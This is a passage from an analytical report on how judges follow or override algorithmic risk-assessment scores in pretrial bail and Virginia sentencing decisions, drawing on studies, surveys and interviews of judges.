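On average, judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points compared with following the tool at the same release rate. The table gives a rough version of this comparison, and its last column is the product of the first two.

| How the city chooses whom to release | Share released | Misconduct rate among those released | People who misbehave, per 100 defendants |
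|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' actual decisions | 83% | 15.9% | 13.2 |
| The tool's own recommendations | 84.5% | 13.8% | 11.7 |
| A lottery with the judges' release rate | 83% | 14.7% | 12.2 |
| Releasing everyone | 100% | 14.7% | 14.7 |

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 69% of judges would have had a lower misconduct rate if they had picked people at random. The table implies that judges as a whole also did worse than random selection, because only about 9% of the people they jailed would have misbehaved if released, compared with 16% of the people they did release.

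The comparison with a lottery is much less certain than the comparison with the tool. The 14.7% figure has a standard error of one point, so the true figure could easily be as high as the judges' 15.9%. The 69% figure has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share of judges who did worse than a lottery could be less than half. The 90% figure has a standard error of six points, which leaves little doubt that most judges did worse than the tool.

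The tool was not very good either. Its misconduct rate was only about one percentage point lower than the lottery's. Fewer than 15.5% of defendants would have misbehaved if released, so a perfect predictor could have released the same share of defendants, 84.5%, with no misconduct. The study shows that most overrides made a modest tool's results worse, but not that the tool could reliably identify dangerous people.

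Angelova and colleagues also point out that the city could release everyone and have a lower misconduct rate than it has now. But that rate is a share of those released, and about 1,950 more people would be released each year. The number who misbehave would therefore rise from about 13 to 15 per 100 defendants, as the last column shows.

The differences between judges don't seem to be due to luck. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. If a judge's misconduct rate was predicted from the first half to be one point higher than the tool's, it was on average 0.69 points higher in the second half.

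### What the better judges did differently

The estimates for individual judges were too noisy to identify the best 10%, so Angelova and colleagues separated the judges who were at least 90% likely to be worse than the tool from the rest. The stronger group's misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the tool's on average, and the weaker group's was 3.5 points above it. For those averages to produce the overall figure of 2.4, the stronger group must have handled about a fifth of the cases, so it probably includes some judges who were no better than the tool.

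The two groups overrode the tool about equally often, and they treated the facts that the tool also uses in much the same way. For example, both were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release someone on probation or parole than someone else with the same score. They differed more in how they used information that the tool leaves out:

- Weaker judges were more likely to jail people who had no phone number or lived out of state, although neither fact was a particularly good predictor of misconduct.
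- They were also more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, or people with an aggravating factor in the report, such as a threat to a victim. These facts did predict misconduct.
- In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, stronger judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money when deciding whether to set cash bail. Weaker judges gave more weight to demographic facts, especially race.

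Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the evidence on better judges suggestive because 62 judges is a small sample, and the survey is even smaller. Consistent mistakes in using the information in the reports account for only about one point of the weaker group's 3.5-point disadvantage. Angelova and colleagues attribute most of the rest to inconsistency: a weaker judge might treat similar defendants differently from one day to the next.

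Judges were inconsistent partly because they reacted to other defendants' cases. After a judge heard a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a killing or another serious violent crime, that judge's release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts. The drop was ten points for non-white defendants and under one point for white defendants. It was mostly among people the tool had recommended for release, and it soon faded. Weaker judges' release rates fell by 5.6 points, while stronger judges' rates barely changed, though the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

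The groups also attached different conditions to release. Weaker judges set money bail about ten percentage points more often for people with the same score. The report did not cover defendants' finances, so these judges were partly guessing who could pay. Stronger judges more often ordered supervision, or conditions about drugs and alcohol. If those conditions prevented some misconduct, a judge could have a low misconduct rate without being better at predicting who would misbehave.

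Judges' years of experience, sex, race, party and whether they had a law degree made no clear difference to whether they were in the stronger group. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in it, but when researchers test this many characteristics, one may look important by chance. Inquest (2025), a publication on criminal justice, reports that former police officers and prosecutors on New York's bench are more likely than other judges to detain people charged with violent felonies. This is evidence that these judges are stricter, but it doesn't show that their predictions are worse.

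### Overrides before an election

The same three researchers also studied whether judges use a tool better when the public is watching. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) compares 17 judges who faced re-election in 2017 with 38 who didn't, over 38,953 bail hearings. The two groups heard very similar cases, and the tool recommended detaining 20% of defendants in each.

Over the whole period, judges released about two-thirds of the people the tool recommended detaining. The researchers found that judges on the ballot briefly detained many more of these people just before the election. The tool's recommendations were equally advisory in the months before and after the vote, so their legal status can't explain the change. The change also doesn't show that judges had come to trust the tool, because a judge who wanted to look tough and never checked the recommendation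 would also have jailed more people with long records.

Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, and the researchers conclude that this kind of public scrutiny doesn't lead judges to use the tool more effectively. But the study could easily have missed an improvement. Suppose the judges on the ballot detained an extra 10% of the high-risk fifth of defendants, or 2% of all defendants. If 30% of those people would otherwise have misbehaved, overall misconduct would fall by only 0.6 percentage points. The study's appendix lists 9,513 cases for these judges over almost three years, or fewer than 900 a quarter, so the misconduct rate would typically vary by about a point from quarter to quarter by chance.

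### Judges who release more of the people a tool recommends

RAND's 2024 study found that some judges follow release recommendations far more often than others. Judges who departed from the tool often penalised criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more than the tool did. A judge's age, previous job and the area they represented all helped predict how often they followed the tool, but half of the variation was unrelated to any characteristic the researchers could observe. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* also found "tremendous variation" between judges in Kentucky and Virginia.

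The judges who most often followed release recommendations released more than three times as many defendants as the judges who followed them least often. Yet the two groups' defendants had the same recidivism rate. RAND counted everyone assigned to a judge, whether or not the judge released them, so the selective labels problem doesn't affect this comparison. The comparison is valid only if the two groups of judges had similar defendants.

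The extra detention doesn't seem to have made the public safer, which is surprising because people can't commit crimes in the community while they are in jail. Perhaps the stricter judges mostly detained people who wouldn't have reoffended. Or detention may have prevented some crimes at first but led to others later, for instance because people lost their jobs.

Racial gaps in detention were smaller among judges who followed the tool's recommendations more often. RAND concludes that judges who rarely follow the recommendations would release more people and narrow racial gaps, without harming public safety, if they followed them more often.

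This is good evidence that the stricter judges could safely be more lenient, but weaker evidence about the tool's value, since lenient judges' decisions match most release recommendations anyway. A judge who releases nearly everyone will also have a small racial gap in detention, because that judge detains few people of any race. Angelova and colleagues' method avoids this problem by comparing each judge with the tool at the same release rate.

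They also tested whether the less accurate judges were racially fairer. On average, about a third of judges had smaller racial gaps than the tool among defendants equally likely to misbehave. But these tended to be the more accurate judges, so concern for racial fairness probably doesn't explain why the others were less accurate.

### What a misconduct rate leaves out

A judge might release a high-risk parent because nobody else can look after the children. If the parent then misses court, the decision counts as a mistake in the study, even if the judge knowingly accepted the risk. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) makes the general point that accuracy may not be a court's only or most important goal.

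This objection is weaker in the city Angelova and colleagues studied than in most places. The law there lets judges consider only the risk of a missed court date or a new arrest, so they can't legally release someone for the children's sake. The researchers also found similar results when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the tool. Results varied more across groups of defendants, such as older and younger people, but in each group at least 74% of judges did worse than the tool.

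In New York, bail is meant only to bring people back to court, so a measure that included new arrests could penalise judges for obeying the law. Angelova and colleagues accept that their method is hard to apply to sentencing, where judges can lawfully pursue several aims at once.

An arrest is also an imperfect measure of crime, since it depends on where police patrol and whom they stop. If judges were better than the tool at predicting crimes that never led to an arrest, this study would not detect it. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that choosing what a tool should predict is a value judgement, but that any gap between the chosen outcome and the one it is meant to stand for is a matter of fact.

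The share of judges who do worse than the tool also depends on how good the tool is. Angelova and colleagues tested a tool built for the city that used it, and 90% of judges did worse than the tool. When they replaced it with a more sophisticated machine learning model, the share rose to 95%. A poor tool would presumably lower the share. Raji and Liu calculated that the PSA's recommendations were right in only about 54% of the trial cases they used. That figure is rough because it relies on the outcomes people had under the judge's actual decision, but even an average judge might improve on the advice of a tool that weak.

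A judge whose overrides have a poor average can still be right to override some scores. Suppose a defendant has a high score for missing court because of two missed dates last year, but hospital records show that the person was in intensive care on both. The judge would almost certainly be right to disregard those dates. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* gives errors in the data and unusual facts as reasons to let people override a rule.

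Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single policy on overrides suits every judge. A rule that bound all 62 judges to the tool's ranking would have reduced misconduct on average, but it would have stopped the best judges from improving on that ranking. They suggest giving judges regular feedback on released defendants who misbehaved, and adding to the tool the information that the best judges use. A court could also limit overrides to listed reasons, such as a mistake in the record. The judges in this study could override for any reason, so their results don't show how well they would do under a narrower rule.

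## Virginia's sentencing scores

A bail judge who overrides a risk score usually disagrees with it about risk, but a sentencing judge may also depart from the score to make the punishment fair. The most detailed study of how scores affect real sentences comes from Virginia, which added two risk tools to its sentencing guidelines in 2001 and 2002. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the tool for nonviolent offenders, but that the tool led to no detectable fall in incarceration or improvement in public safety. A longer draft with the same title (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) also covers the tool for sex offenders.

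### Two tools with opposite purposes

In 1994, Virginia abolished parole, required prisoners to serve at least 85% of their sentences and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. According to *Assessing Risk*, the state planned to make room in its prisons by locking up fewer nonviolent offenders. The legislature set a goal of diverting 25% of them from jail or prison, and asked the new Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission to build a tool for choosing whom to divert.

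The nonviolent tool went statewide in July 2002. It covers people convicted of drug offences, larceny or fraud who have no violent convictions and for whom the guidelines recommend jail or prison. It predicts whether someone will be convicted of another felony within three years of returning to the community. Points depend on the offence, age, sex, job, marital status and criminal record. The Commission set the cut-off to pick out the 25% of defendants with the lowest scores, then raised it by three points in 2004.

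A probation officer or prosecutor fills in the worksheets, and the judge receives them before sentencing. The cover page shows the sentence range that the guidelines recommend. Below it is a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", which the officer ticks if the defendant scored below the cut-off. For someone facing a year or less in jail, the alternative is probation or another sentence without jail. For someone facing prison, it can also be a shorter stay in jail. The score itself is on a later page, and the worksheets don't give the defendant's chance of reoffending.

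According to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission, state law requires these worksheets in every felony case the guidelines cover, and judges must announce in court that they have reviewed them. The guidelines are voluntary, but a judge who goes outside them must give a written reason.

If the box is ticked, both the original range and the alternative comply with the guidelines, so a judge can choose either prison or the alternative without explaining why. If the box is blank, a judge who chooses probation has to write a reason. The tick could therefore change a decision just by removing the need to write one. Some judges presumably hadn't realised that the alternative complies, because the Commission later proposed telling them on the cover sheet that following the recommendation "is not considered a departure from the guidelines", according to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's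 *Virginia Sentencing Commission References Wilson Center Work, UVA Colleagues in Annual Report*.

The sex offender tool, which began in July 2001, permits longer sentences. It has three cut-offs, which raise the top of the recommended range by 50%, 100% or 300%. If the guidelines recommend five to ten years, for example, a judge can give a high-scoring defendant up to 15, 20 or 40 years, depending on the score, and still be within them. The top of the range stays the same for defendants who score below the first cut-off.

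### Sentences on either side of the cut-off

Stevenson and Doleac compared the sentences of people just above and just below each cut-off, as Albright did with bail in Kentucky. They found no sudden change at the cut-off in defendants' age, race or earlier convictions, which suggests that officers hadn't been adjusting scores to get people a tick.

Nonviolent offenders just above the cut-off, who had no tick, were six percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison than those just below it. The 2019 draft reports that their sentences were about 23% longer. The published article's *Online Appendix* (2023) reports a difference of about 1.75 months, compared with an average sentence of 10.7 months. Sex offenders just above the first cut-off were also six percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 34% longer.

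Judges are probably not the only cause of these differences. Roughly 88% of Virginia's felony convictions come from guilty pleas, often after the prosecutor and defence lawyer have agreed on a sentence. Both can see the risk assessment while they negotiate. A prosecutor might offer probation because of a tick, and the judge might then approve the deal.

Judges chose the alternative for 44% of the nonviolent defendants who had a tick and 16% of those who didn't. Much of this 28-point gap probably reflects differences between the defendants, since the gap in incarceration was only six points at the cut-off, where defendants are nearly alike. Some judges may also have had nowhere to send people. Garrett and Monahan found in *Judging Risk* that use of alternatives varied widely between judges and court circuits, and was related to the mental health and addiction services available locally.

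### Why incarceration didn't fall

The comparison at the cut-off can't show whether the tool reduced incarceration overall. A six-point gap could mean judges became more lenient towards people with a tick, harsher towards people without one, or both. Stevenson and Doleac therefore compared sentences in the two years before July 2002 with those in the two years after. They used people convicted of felonies the tool didn't cover as the comparison group.

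Before the tool, about 79% of eligible defendants went to jail or prison. In the published version, that share rose by an estimated one percentage point relative to the comparison group, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. Sentences became about 4% longer, and both changes could be due to chance.

If the tick had made judges more lenient, enough defendants had one that the average would probably have changed noticeably. About 34% of scored defendants had a tick. If it had cut their chance of incarceration by six percentage points and had no effect on anyone else, incarceration among scored defendants would have fallen by about 0.34 × 6 = 2 points. Only about 70% of people who seemed eligible were scored, so the fall among everyone who seemed eligible would have been about 1.4 points. The margin of error rules out a fall of more than about 0.7 points.

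Stevenson and Doleac's explanation is that judges responded as much to a blank box as to a tick. A judge who used to give probation to some defendants with middling scores may have taken the missing recommendation as a reason for jail. The legislature intended a blank box to have no effect, since the guidelines for those defendants hadn't changed. But a blank box showed that a defendant wasn't in the low-risk group, and some judges seem to have acted on that. In the 2019 draft's estimates, sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted scores and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest.

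Something similar may have happened in the opposite direction with sex offenders. The tool only allowed for longer sentences, but after it was introduced, the share of people convicted of rape who were incarcerated fell by five percentage points, from 96%, and their sentences became about 24% shorter. Sentences for sexual assault rose. Stevenson and Doleac (2023), in *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessments at Sentencing*, explain that the tool raised only the top of the recommended range for rape, but raised both the top and the bottom for sexual assault, which made leniency harder.

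That explains why the two offences differed, but not why rape sentences fell. Like Albright in Kentucky, Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges felt protected from blame, in this case by a low score. Several Virginia judges suggested this too, but the researchers didn't measure blame. Virginia had only about 245 rape convictions a year at the time, so the fall in rape sentences is less certain than the results for the nonviolent tool.

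### Why reoffending didn't fall

The share of eligible defendants convicted of a new felony within three years of sentencing rose by 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance. One would expect a fall if judges had shifted incarceration from low-risk to high-risk people, even if total incarceration stayed the same. Measured from release instead of sentencing, the rise was 1.6 points, which is harder to attribute to chance. But new felony *charges* hardly changed, so the rise in convictions is weak evidence that the tool increased reoffending.

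One possible reason is that prison makes high-risk people more likely to reoffend after release, which could cancel out the crimes prevented while they are locked up. Stevenson and Doleac found no sign of this. People just above the cut-off, who were incarcerated more often, were eight percentage points less likely than those just below it to face a new felony charge within three years, and six points less likely within seven. The eight-point drop is suspiciously large. Only about six more people in every 100 were incarcerated above the cut-off, so preventing charges against all six would not fully explain it. Longer sentences for the others may explain some of the rest, but chance probably contributed too. There was no significant difference in new felony *convictions*.

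A better explanation is that the tool was weak. Its AUC was 0.579, near the bottom of the range for sentencing tools and not far above the 0.5 expected from random guessing. A machine learning model that Stevenson and Doleac built with much more information, including race, reached only 0.591. They point out that the tool scores only people convicted of fairly minor, nonviolent felonies, who are harder to tell apart than a more varied group would be.

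The tool could also have failed to reduce crime because judges had other aims besides preventing it.

### Whom judges treated differently from the score

To look for those aims, Stevenson and Doleac compared people with the same risk score and the same recommended sentence. The table gives their final estimates, which also account for the judge and their own model's prediction. They counted any sentence under two weeks, including no time, as two weeks, so the differences partly reflect who went to jail at all.

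| Defendant | Effect on the risk score | Sentence compared with similar defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Under 23 | Raises it, as for everyone under 30 | 23% shorter |
| Female | Lowers it | 12% shorter |
| Married | Lowers it | 8% shorter |
| Unemployed | Raises it | 7% shorter |
| Black | Not counted | 13% longer |

Judges partly undid the tool's penalties for being young or out of work. But they were also more lenient towards women and married people, whose scores were already lower because of their sex or marital status. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that some of these differences come from mercy, such as reluctance to separate mothers from their children, or sympathy for someone who sells drugs because they can't find a job.

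Leniency towards some defendants doesn't explain the longer sentences for Black defendants. The researchers' model, which used race as a predictor, should have picked up some of the real differences in risk that judges might have noticed and the score missed, but adding the model barely changed the estimate. This doesn't prove bias, because the model predicts only slightly better than a coin toss and can't account for every difference in risk, and the guidelines may not capture everything about how serious a crime was.

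The tool itself also favoured white defendants, who were 11 percentage points more likely to get a tick than Black defendants with the same recommended sentence. This was mainly because of differences in past incarceration, employment, sex and marital status. Even so, the gap between Black and white defendants' sentences didn't detectably widen across Virginia after the tool was introduced, perhaps because judges had already been treating the two groups differently. But the study couldn't rule out a moderate increase.

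The 2019 draft found that the racial gap did widen among the half of judges whose sentences changed most at the cut-off. Black defendants' sentences grew by about 17% relative to white defendants', and their chance of incarceration rose by about four percentage points. Judges who respond strongly to a score may differ from their colleagues in other ways, so this doesn't show that every judge would widen the gap by using the tool more.

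### Youth as a risk and as a reason for leniency

Age accounts for the largest departures. Being under 30 adds 13 points to the nonviolent score, while five or more adult incarcerations add only 9. Giving youth this much weight makes sense as a prediction, because young people reoffend more. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, because young people are more impulsive and less mature, and many stop breaking the law as they grow up.

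Stevenson and Slobogin, in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, warn that a judge who relies on a risk score may never weigh these two considerations against each other, because the score doesn't show how much of it comes from age. A Virginia judge who sees a blank box for a 20-year-old can't tell from the cover page whether the reason is a bad record or just the defendant's age.

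The warning was partly right. After Virginia introduced the tool, people under 23 became about four percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, relative to older defendants, and their sentences grew by about 12%. But judges were still six to seven percentage points more likely to give alternatives to them than to older people with the same score and recommended sentence, whether or not they had a tick.

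Stevenson and Doleac think that earlier research may have overestimated how often judges misjudge risk, because it would count this kind of leniency as a mistake. They expect judges to be just as reluctant to jail teenagers before trial, even where bail law is only about risk.

### If judges had always followed the tool

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if every defendant with a tick had received an alternative. The results depend on what counts as an "alternative" for people facing prison, and on how defendants without a tick are treated. The table compares four versions of the simulation, taken from the published study's appendix, with what judges actually did. All figures are percentage-point changes after the tool was introduced.

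| Sentence for people with a tick | Sentence for people without one | Incarceration overall | Under-23s relative to older people | Black relative to white defendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What judges actually gave | What judges actually gave | +1 | +4 | −1 |
| No jail or prison | What judges actually gave | −19 | +12 | +3 |
| No jail, or 12 months in jail if facing prison | What judges actually gave | −7 | +8 | 0 |
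| No jail or prison | Average for the same score and recommended sentence | −7 | +16 | +1 |
| No jail, or 12 months in jail if facing prison | Average for the same score and recommended sentence | +5 | +11 | −2 |

The last row shows a rise in incarceration, but this is probably an artefact of the averaging. If five people with the same score get a year in jail each and a sixth gets probation, the average is ten months, so the simulation counts all six as jailed. The two versions that keep judges' actual decisions for people without a tick are more informative. They suggest that following every recommendation would have cut the incarceration rate among eligible defendants by 7 to 19 percentage points.

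Young people would have gained less than others, since they were less likely to get a tick. In every version, their chance of incarceration would have risen by at least eight percentage points relative to older people's, compared with the actual rise of four points. The effect on racial disparities is much less clear. In the most lenient version, Black defendants' sentences would have grown by about 18% relative to white defendants'. In the others, the change is small enough to be due to chance.

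The simulation assumes that nobody would have behaved differently if the recommendations had been binding. But if prosecutors had known that judges had to follow a recommendation against prison, they might have charged some people with offences that the tool doesn't cover, or insisted on different plea deals. The officers who fill in the worksheets would also have had more reason to manipulate the scores. And the simulation doesn't estimate how many of the released people would have committed new crimes, so the fall in incarceration isn't necessarily a net benefit.

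Even with these doubts, the gap between a one-point rise and a seven-point fall is large. The legislature wanted a tool that would send fewer people to prison, but judges treated it more as a way of deciding whom to send. The guidelines couldn't prevent this because the recommendation was only advisory, and a judge who chose prison despite a recommendation against it was still following them.

### How use of the nonviolent tool faded

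The tool influenced sentences most when it was new. The gap at the cut-off was largest in the first two fiscal years, 2003 and 2004. It had shrunk by 2005, and for most later periods Stevenson and Doleac couldn't distinguish it from zero. The share of people with a tick who received an alternative also fell, from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017.

The falling share is weaker evidence than the shrinking gap. When the Commission raised the cut-off in 2004, people with slightly higher scores began to get ticks. Judges may have been less willing to keep these people out of jail, which could have lowered the share even if judges' attitude to the tool stayed the same. The gap at the cut-off avoids this problem because it is always measured between people with nearly equal scores.

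Kentucky's judges also drifted back towards their old habits after a few years. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that the effects of novelty and initial training wore off in Virginia, or that judges tried the tool and didn't find it useful. In a survey they cite, only about half of Virginia's judges said they always or almost always considered its results. Since 2009, the legislature has considered judges' compliance with the guidelines when deciding whether to reappoint them, but this gave judges no reason to follow the tool's recommendation, because ignoring it also counts as compliance.

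Counting the people who receive alternatives would not have revealed any of this. About 21% of eligible defendants were already avoiding jail and prison before the tool existed. Garrett and Monahan report that in 2016, 46% of the people assessed were in the low-risk group and 42% of those received an alternative. That is about 19% of everyone assessed, which seems fairly close to the legislature's goal of 25%.

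Virginia hasn't abandoned either tool, and the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission reported on both in its 2025 annual report. The commission revised the tool for nonviolent offenses in 2013, removing employment and marital status. Stevenson and Doleac found no change in sentences, racial gaps or reoffending afterwards, as one would expect if judges were no longer paying much attention to the tool.

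### Sentencing evidence beyond Virginia

Wisconsin, where *Loomis* arose, has a much larger set of sentencing records. In *Judging Disparities*, Ash and Marangon (2024) used about a million criminal cases from 2005 to 2017 to train a machine learning model to predict who would reoffend within two years. They found that judges were more likely to incarcerate people the model scored as higher risk. The decisions of experienced judges tracked the scores more closely than those of newer judges.

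No judge saw these scores, so the scores did not influence the sentences that agreed with them. The study also doesn't show how Wisconsin judges would sentence without any risk tool, since some of them were receiving COMPAS scores during those years.

There is much less evidence on sentencing than on bail, where researchers have run randomised trials in two states and compared dozens of judges in one city. In 2019, Stevenson and Doleac counted 28 states that used risk tools at sentencing. They described their study as the first to measure how such a tool changes outcomes compared with sentencing without one. Its main results cover drug, larceny and fraud cases from the early 2000s.

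Virginia's results also come from a form with a tick box that recommends a specific alternative sentence. A COMPAS report might influence a Wisconsin judge less, because it doesn't recommend a sentence, or more, because a bar showing a score of ten is harder to overlook than an unticked box.

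## Interviews, surveys and courtroom observation

Virginia's sentencing records show that judges responded less to the nonviolent tool over time, but they don't show why. Researchers have surveyed judges, interviewed them and watched them in court to learn how they think about scores. Judges can be mistaken or guarded about what changed a decision, so their accounts are a poor measure of a score's influence. They do, however, describe uses for a score that sentencing and bail records don't capture.

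### What Virginia's judges said

In the winter of 2017–18, Garrett and Monahan mailed an anonymous survey to all 161 of Virginia's circuit court judges, who handle felony cases. Eighty-five (53%) replied. The table gives their answers about sentencing for drug and property crimes, as reported in *Judging Risk*.

| Answer | Share of judges |
|---|---|
| The risk of reoffending should count in the sentence | 8 in 10 |
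| Familiar or very familiar with the tool | 8 in 10 |
| Always or almost always consider its results | About half |
| Usually consider its results | About a third |
| Rely equally on the tool and on their own experience | About half |
| Rely mainly on their own experience | About a third |
| Local alternatives to prison are "less than adequate" | 7 in 10 |
| More alternatives would change their sentencing | Three-quarters |

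For most of the years after 2005, Stevenson and Doleac could detect no difference in sentences at the cut-off for a tick in the "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" box. The tick should have made a clear difference if half of the judges really relied on the tool as much as on their own experience.

Both findings could be right. The survey asked how judges assess the *risk* that someone will reoffend, and a judge can accept the tool's estimate but have nowhere to send the person except jail. One judge wrote that the wait for a first interview after a local mental health referral was thirteen weeks. Another said that several counties in the area had no inpatient treatment.

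Some judges may also have overstated their use of the tool. One admitted ignoring the worksheets, saying, "I also don't go to psychics." But that would be awkward to admit, even anonymously, because state law requires judges to review the worksheets and Virginia's chief justice had written a cover letter encouraging judges to take part in the survey.

The survey categories also don't show how much judges differed in practice. In fiscal 2016, the share of low-risk defendants who received an alternative ranged from 7% under one judge to 85% under another. Some of that range comes from differences in local treatment services and in the defendants. But judges also had little common guidance on how to use the tool. Garrett and Monahan found that judges' training on it consisted of two slides in a 26-slide presentation for new judges.

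Six in ten of the surveyed judges thought that judges would order more alternatives to jail or prison if they had to write down a reason for refusing one to a low-risk defendant, but two-thirds opposed such a rule. One judge estimated that each explanation would take three to ten minutes and slow down the court.

In a survey of 137 judges in 37 states, which Garrett and Monahan cite, many also thought that they assessed risk more accurately than the tools did. The sample wasn't representative, and nobody checked whether those judges were right. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, most bail judges assessed risk less accurately than the tool did.

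### A tool that Pennsylvania's judges ignored

Pennsylvania introduced its own sentencing tool in July 2020. Under the Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument standards*, courts "shall use" it to identify cases where the judge needs more information before sentencing.

The tool gives each defendant 0 to 18 points for age, sex, the current offence, earlier convictions and juvenile record. But the judge doesn't see the total. The sentencing form shows "Additional Information" if the defendant's risk is low or high, and "NA" if it is in between. "Additional Information" is usually advice to order a presentence report, which might help the judge find people suited to an alternative to prison.

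For *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Pruss interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five Pennsylvania counties, three probation officers, and four current or former staff of the state's sentencing commission. Only two of the judges regularly looked at the risk assessment tool's advice, and neither could recall a case in which it had affected whether they ordered a report. Five judges called the tool "useless" or "worthless". One judge did not believe that the county used such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview.

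Pruss argues that the main reasons were organisational. Judges already had settled habits, with some ordering a presentence report after every trial and others almost never ordering one. Nearly half of them didn't find the reports helpful, because in many counties a judge could learn the same things by talking to the defendant. The tool was therefore meant to change a decision that judges had no interest in changing.

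The commission had also removed much of what a judge might have responded to. An earlier version of the tool showed the defendant's score and how it compared with other people's. The commission dropped both after receiving more than 100 mostly hostile submissions from the public. *Legitimacy and Risk Assessment at Sentencing* (Goldrosen and Strange, 2025) describes objections about racial bias, gender discrimination and due process. The critics didn't stop the tool, but they helped make it easy for judges to ignore.

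Judges also knew very little about it. The commission had planned six months of training starting in January 2020, but the pandemic disrupted it. Several judges asked Pruss to show them where the advice appeared on the form. Training may not have helped much, since one judge did the interview while attending an online training session.

Even a judge who understood the advice to order a presentence report could have a good reason to reject it. The report can take 60 days or longer, and a low-risk defendant facing a short sentence might spend that time in jail. One judge refused to keep anyone in jail for eight more weeks "because some computer program said so".

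Distrust of algorithms played a limited part. About half of the judges worried that the tool did not account for a defendant's humanity, and one said they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot". But most supported using risk tools at some stage of a criminal case, and many wanted more data when sentencing. One self-described "cheerleader" for risk assessment preferred the more detailed tool that the county's probation department already used.

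Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached agreed to an interview. This low response rate probably makes the tool look more widely used than it was, because judges interested in risk assessment were more likely to take part, and some who declined said they didn't know enough about the tool. The commission's own analysis also found no change in how often judges ordered reports.

Pruss goes further and argues that the case supports abolishing risk assessment tools, because they use scarce resources and haven't shown good results. The interviews are weaker evidence for abolition, because they concern a label that at most advised judges to get more information. Virginia's tick box recommended an alternative punishment, though it let the judge choose which one, and it did affect sentences in its early years. Pennsylvania hasn't withdrawn its tool, which the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's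 *risk assessment* page still lists.

### Twenty-seven bail judges in four courts

A score is harder for a bail judge to overlook when a pretrial officer presents it at the hearing. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, the sociologist Sino Esthappan interviewed 27 of the 61 judges assigned to pretrial hearings in four large urban counties, one each in the Northwest, Midwest, South and West of the United States. The interviews took place between July 2022 and July 2023.

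Esthappan chose the counties partly for convenience and partly to include different regions, politics and risk tools. Court administrators helped recruit participants by sending out flyers, sharing directories and referring judges. The interviews lasted 52 minutes on average. Esthappan also interviewed 46 pretrial officers, public defenders and prosecutors, and watched 50 hours of hearings in the Midwestern county.

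Most of the judges used a score when it helped with a problem they faced and set it aside otherwise. Esthappan describes three such problems: too little time, a legal requirement to protect the public while imposing the least restrictive conditions, and fear of public criticism.

Time pressure made some judges rely on scores that they would otherwise have questioned. A judge whom Esthappan calls Brown said he normally looks for the reasons behind a high score to see whether he agrees with it. But when he has rushed into court without preparing, he opens the file and goes straight to the number, because "I don't have time to go through all the file." This is close to automation bias, and it suggests that the same judge may rely on the tool much more on a busy day than on a quiet one.

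Judges were most willing to disregard a score when it conflicted with their own view of the charge. Judge Garcia described a 62-year-old defendant who was charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack and had a high score because of a long criminal record. The pretrial office recommended the strictest conditions if the defendant was released. Garcia rejected the recommendation as disproportionate.

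Garcia also worried that the tool could understate risk because it didn't count weapons, and she was especially concerned about high-capacity gun magazines. Months later, Esthappan watched her handle six cases in half an hour from a standard script. In the seventh, the defendant was charged with a battery involving such a magazine. The public defender was arguing for release based on a low score when Garcia interrupted and ordered detention, saying that the charge outweighed the score.

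Garcia's reaction to guns is probably common. Garrett and Monahan cite a 2016 review of more than 1,500 Chicago cases, in which judges set bail for 98% of people charged with gun possession. The tool had recommended bail in only about 5% of those cases.

Fear of bad publicity gave judges another reason to cite a score. Judges in the Southern county spoke of a rule, named after the local newspaper, against making a decision today that would put them in the paper tomorrow. They feared releasing someone who then hurt somebody, but nobody was likely to report that a judge had jailed a person who would have behaved well. Judge Hall said he sometimes used the score as "a justification to do something that a victim doesn't want us to do". If a victim wanted the defendant locked up, he could explain that the law and the score guided his decision.

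Esthappan concludes that judges use scores selectively to legitimise punitive decisions. The interviews support the claim that judges are selective better than the claim that their purpose is punitive. Garcia's decision in the gun case was harsh, but she also rejected a high score to help a defendant, and Hall's example was about being more lenient than the victim wanted. Esthappan didn't count how often judges cited scores for harsher or more lenient decisions, so we can't tell from the interviews whether selective use makes bail harsher overall.

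### How a score can justify a decision without changing it

Most of the hearings Esthappan watched began with the judge saying, "The decisions I make today are guided by a statistically validated risk assessment." Judges cited the score when it supported their decision, but otherwise they habitually said they were ruling "despite" it and added a brief moral assessment of the case.

A judge could do all of this without the score ever affecting a decision. Suppose that a tool recommends release for 60 of 100 defendants and detention for the other 40. The judge decides every case on the charge alone, then checks the score:

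| | Judge releases | Judge detains |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommends release | 35 | 25 |
| Tool recommends detention | 15 | 25 |

The judge's decision matches the recommendation in 35 + 25 = 60 cases. In those cases the judge cites the score as a reason, and in the other 40 the judge says "despite the score". Without the scores, the judge would still release the same 50 people and detain the other 50, so the tool's influence, as defined earlier, is zero. But 60 defendants, including 25 who were detained, heard the judge give the score as a reason for the decision.

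A randomised trial could show that the score had no influence, but the 60% agreement rate can't. But researchers in Dane County and Utah compared the bail that judges set, not the reasons they gave, so their results can't show how often judges used a score only as a justification.

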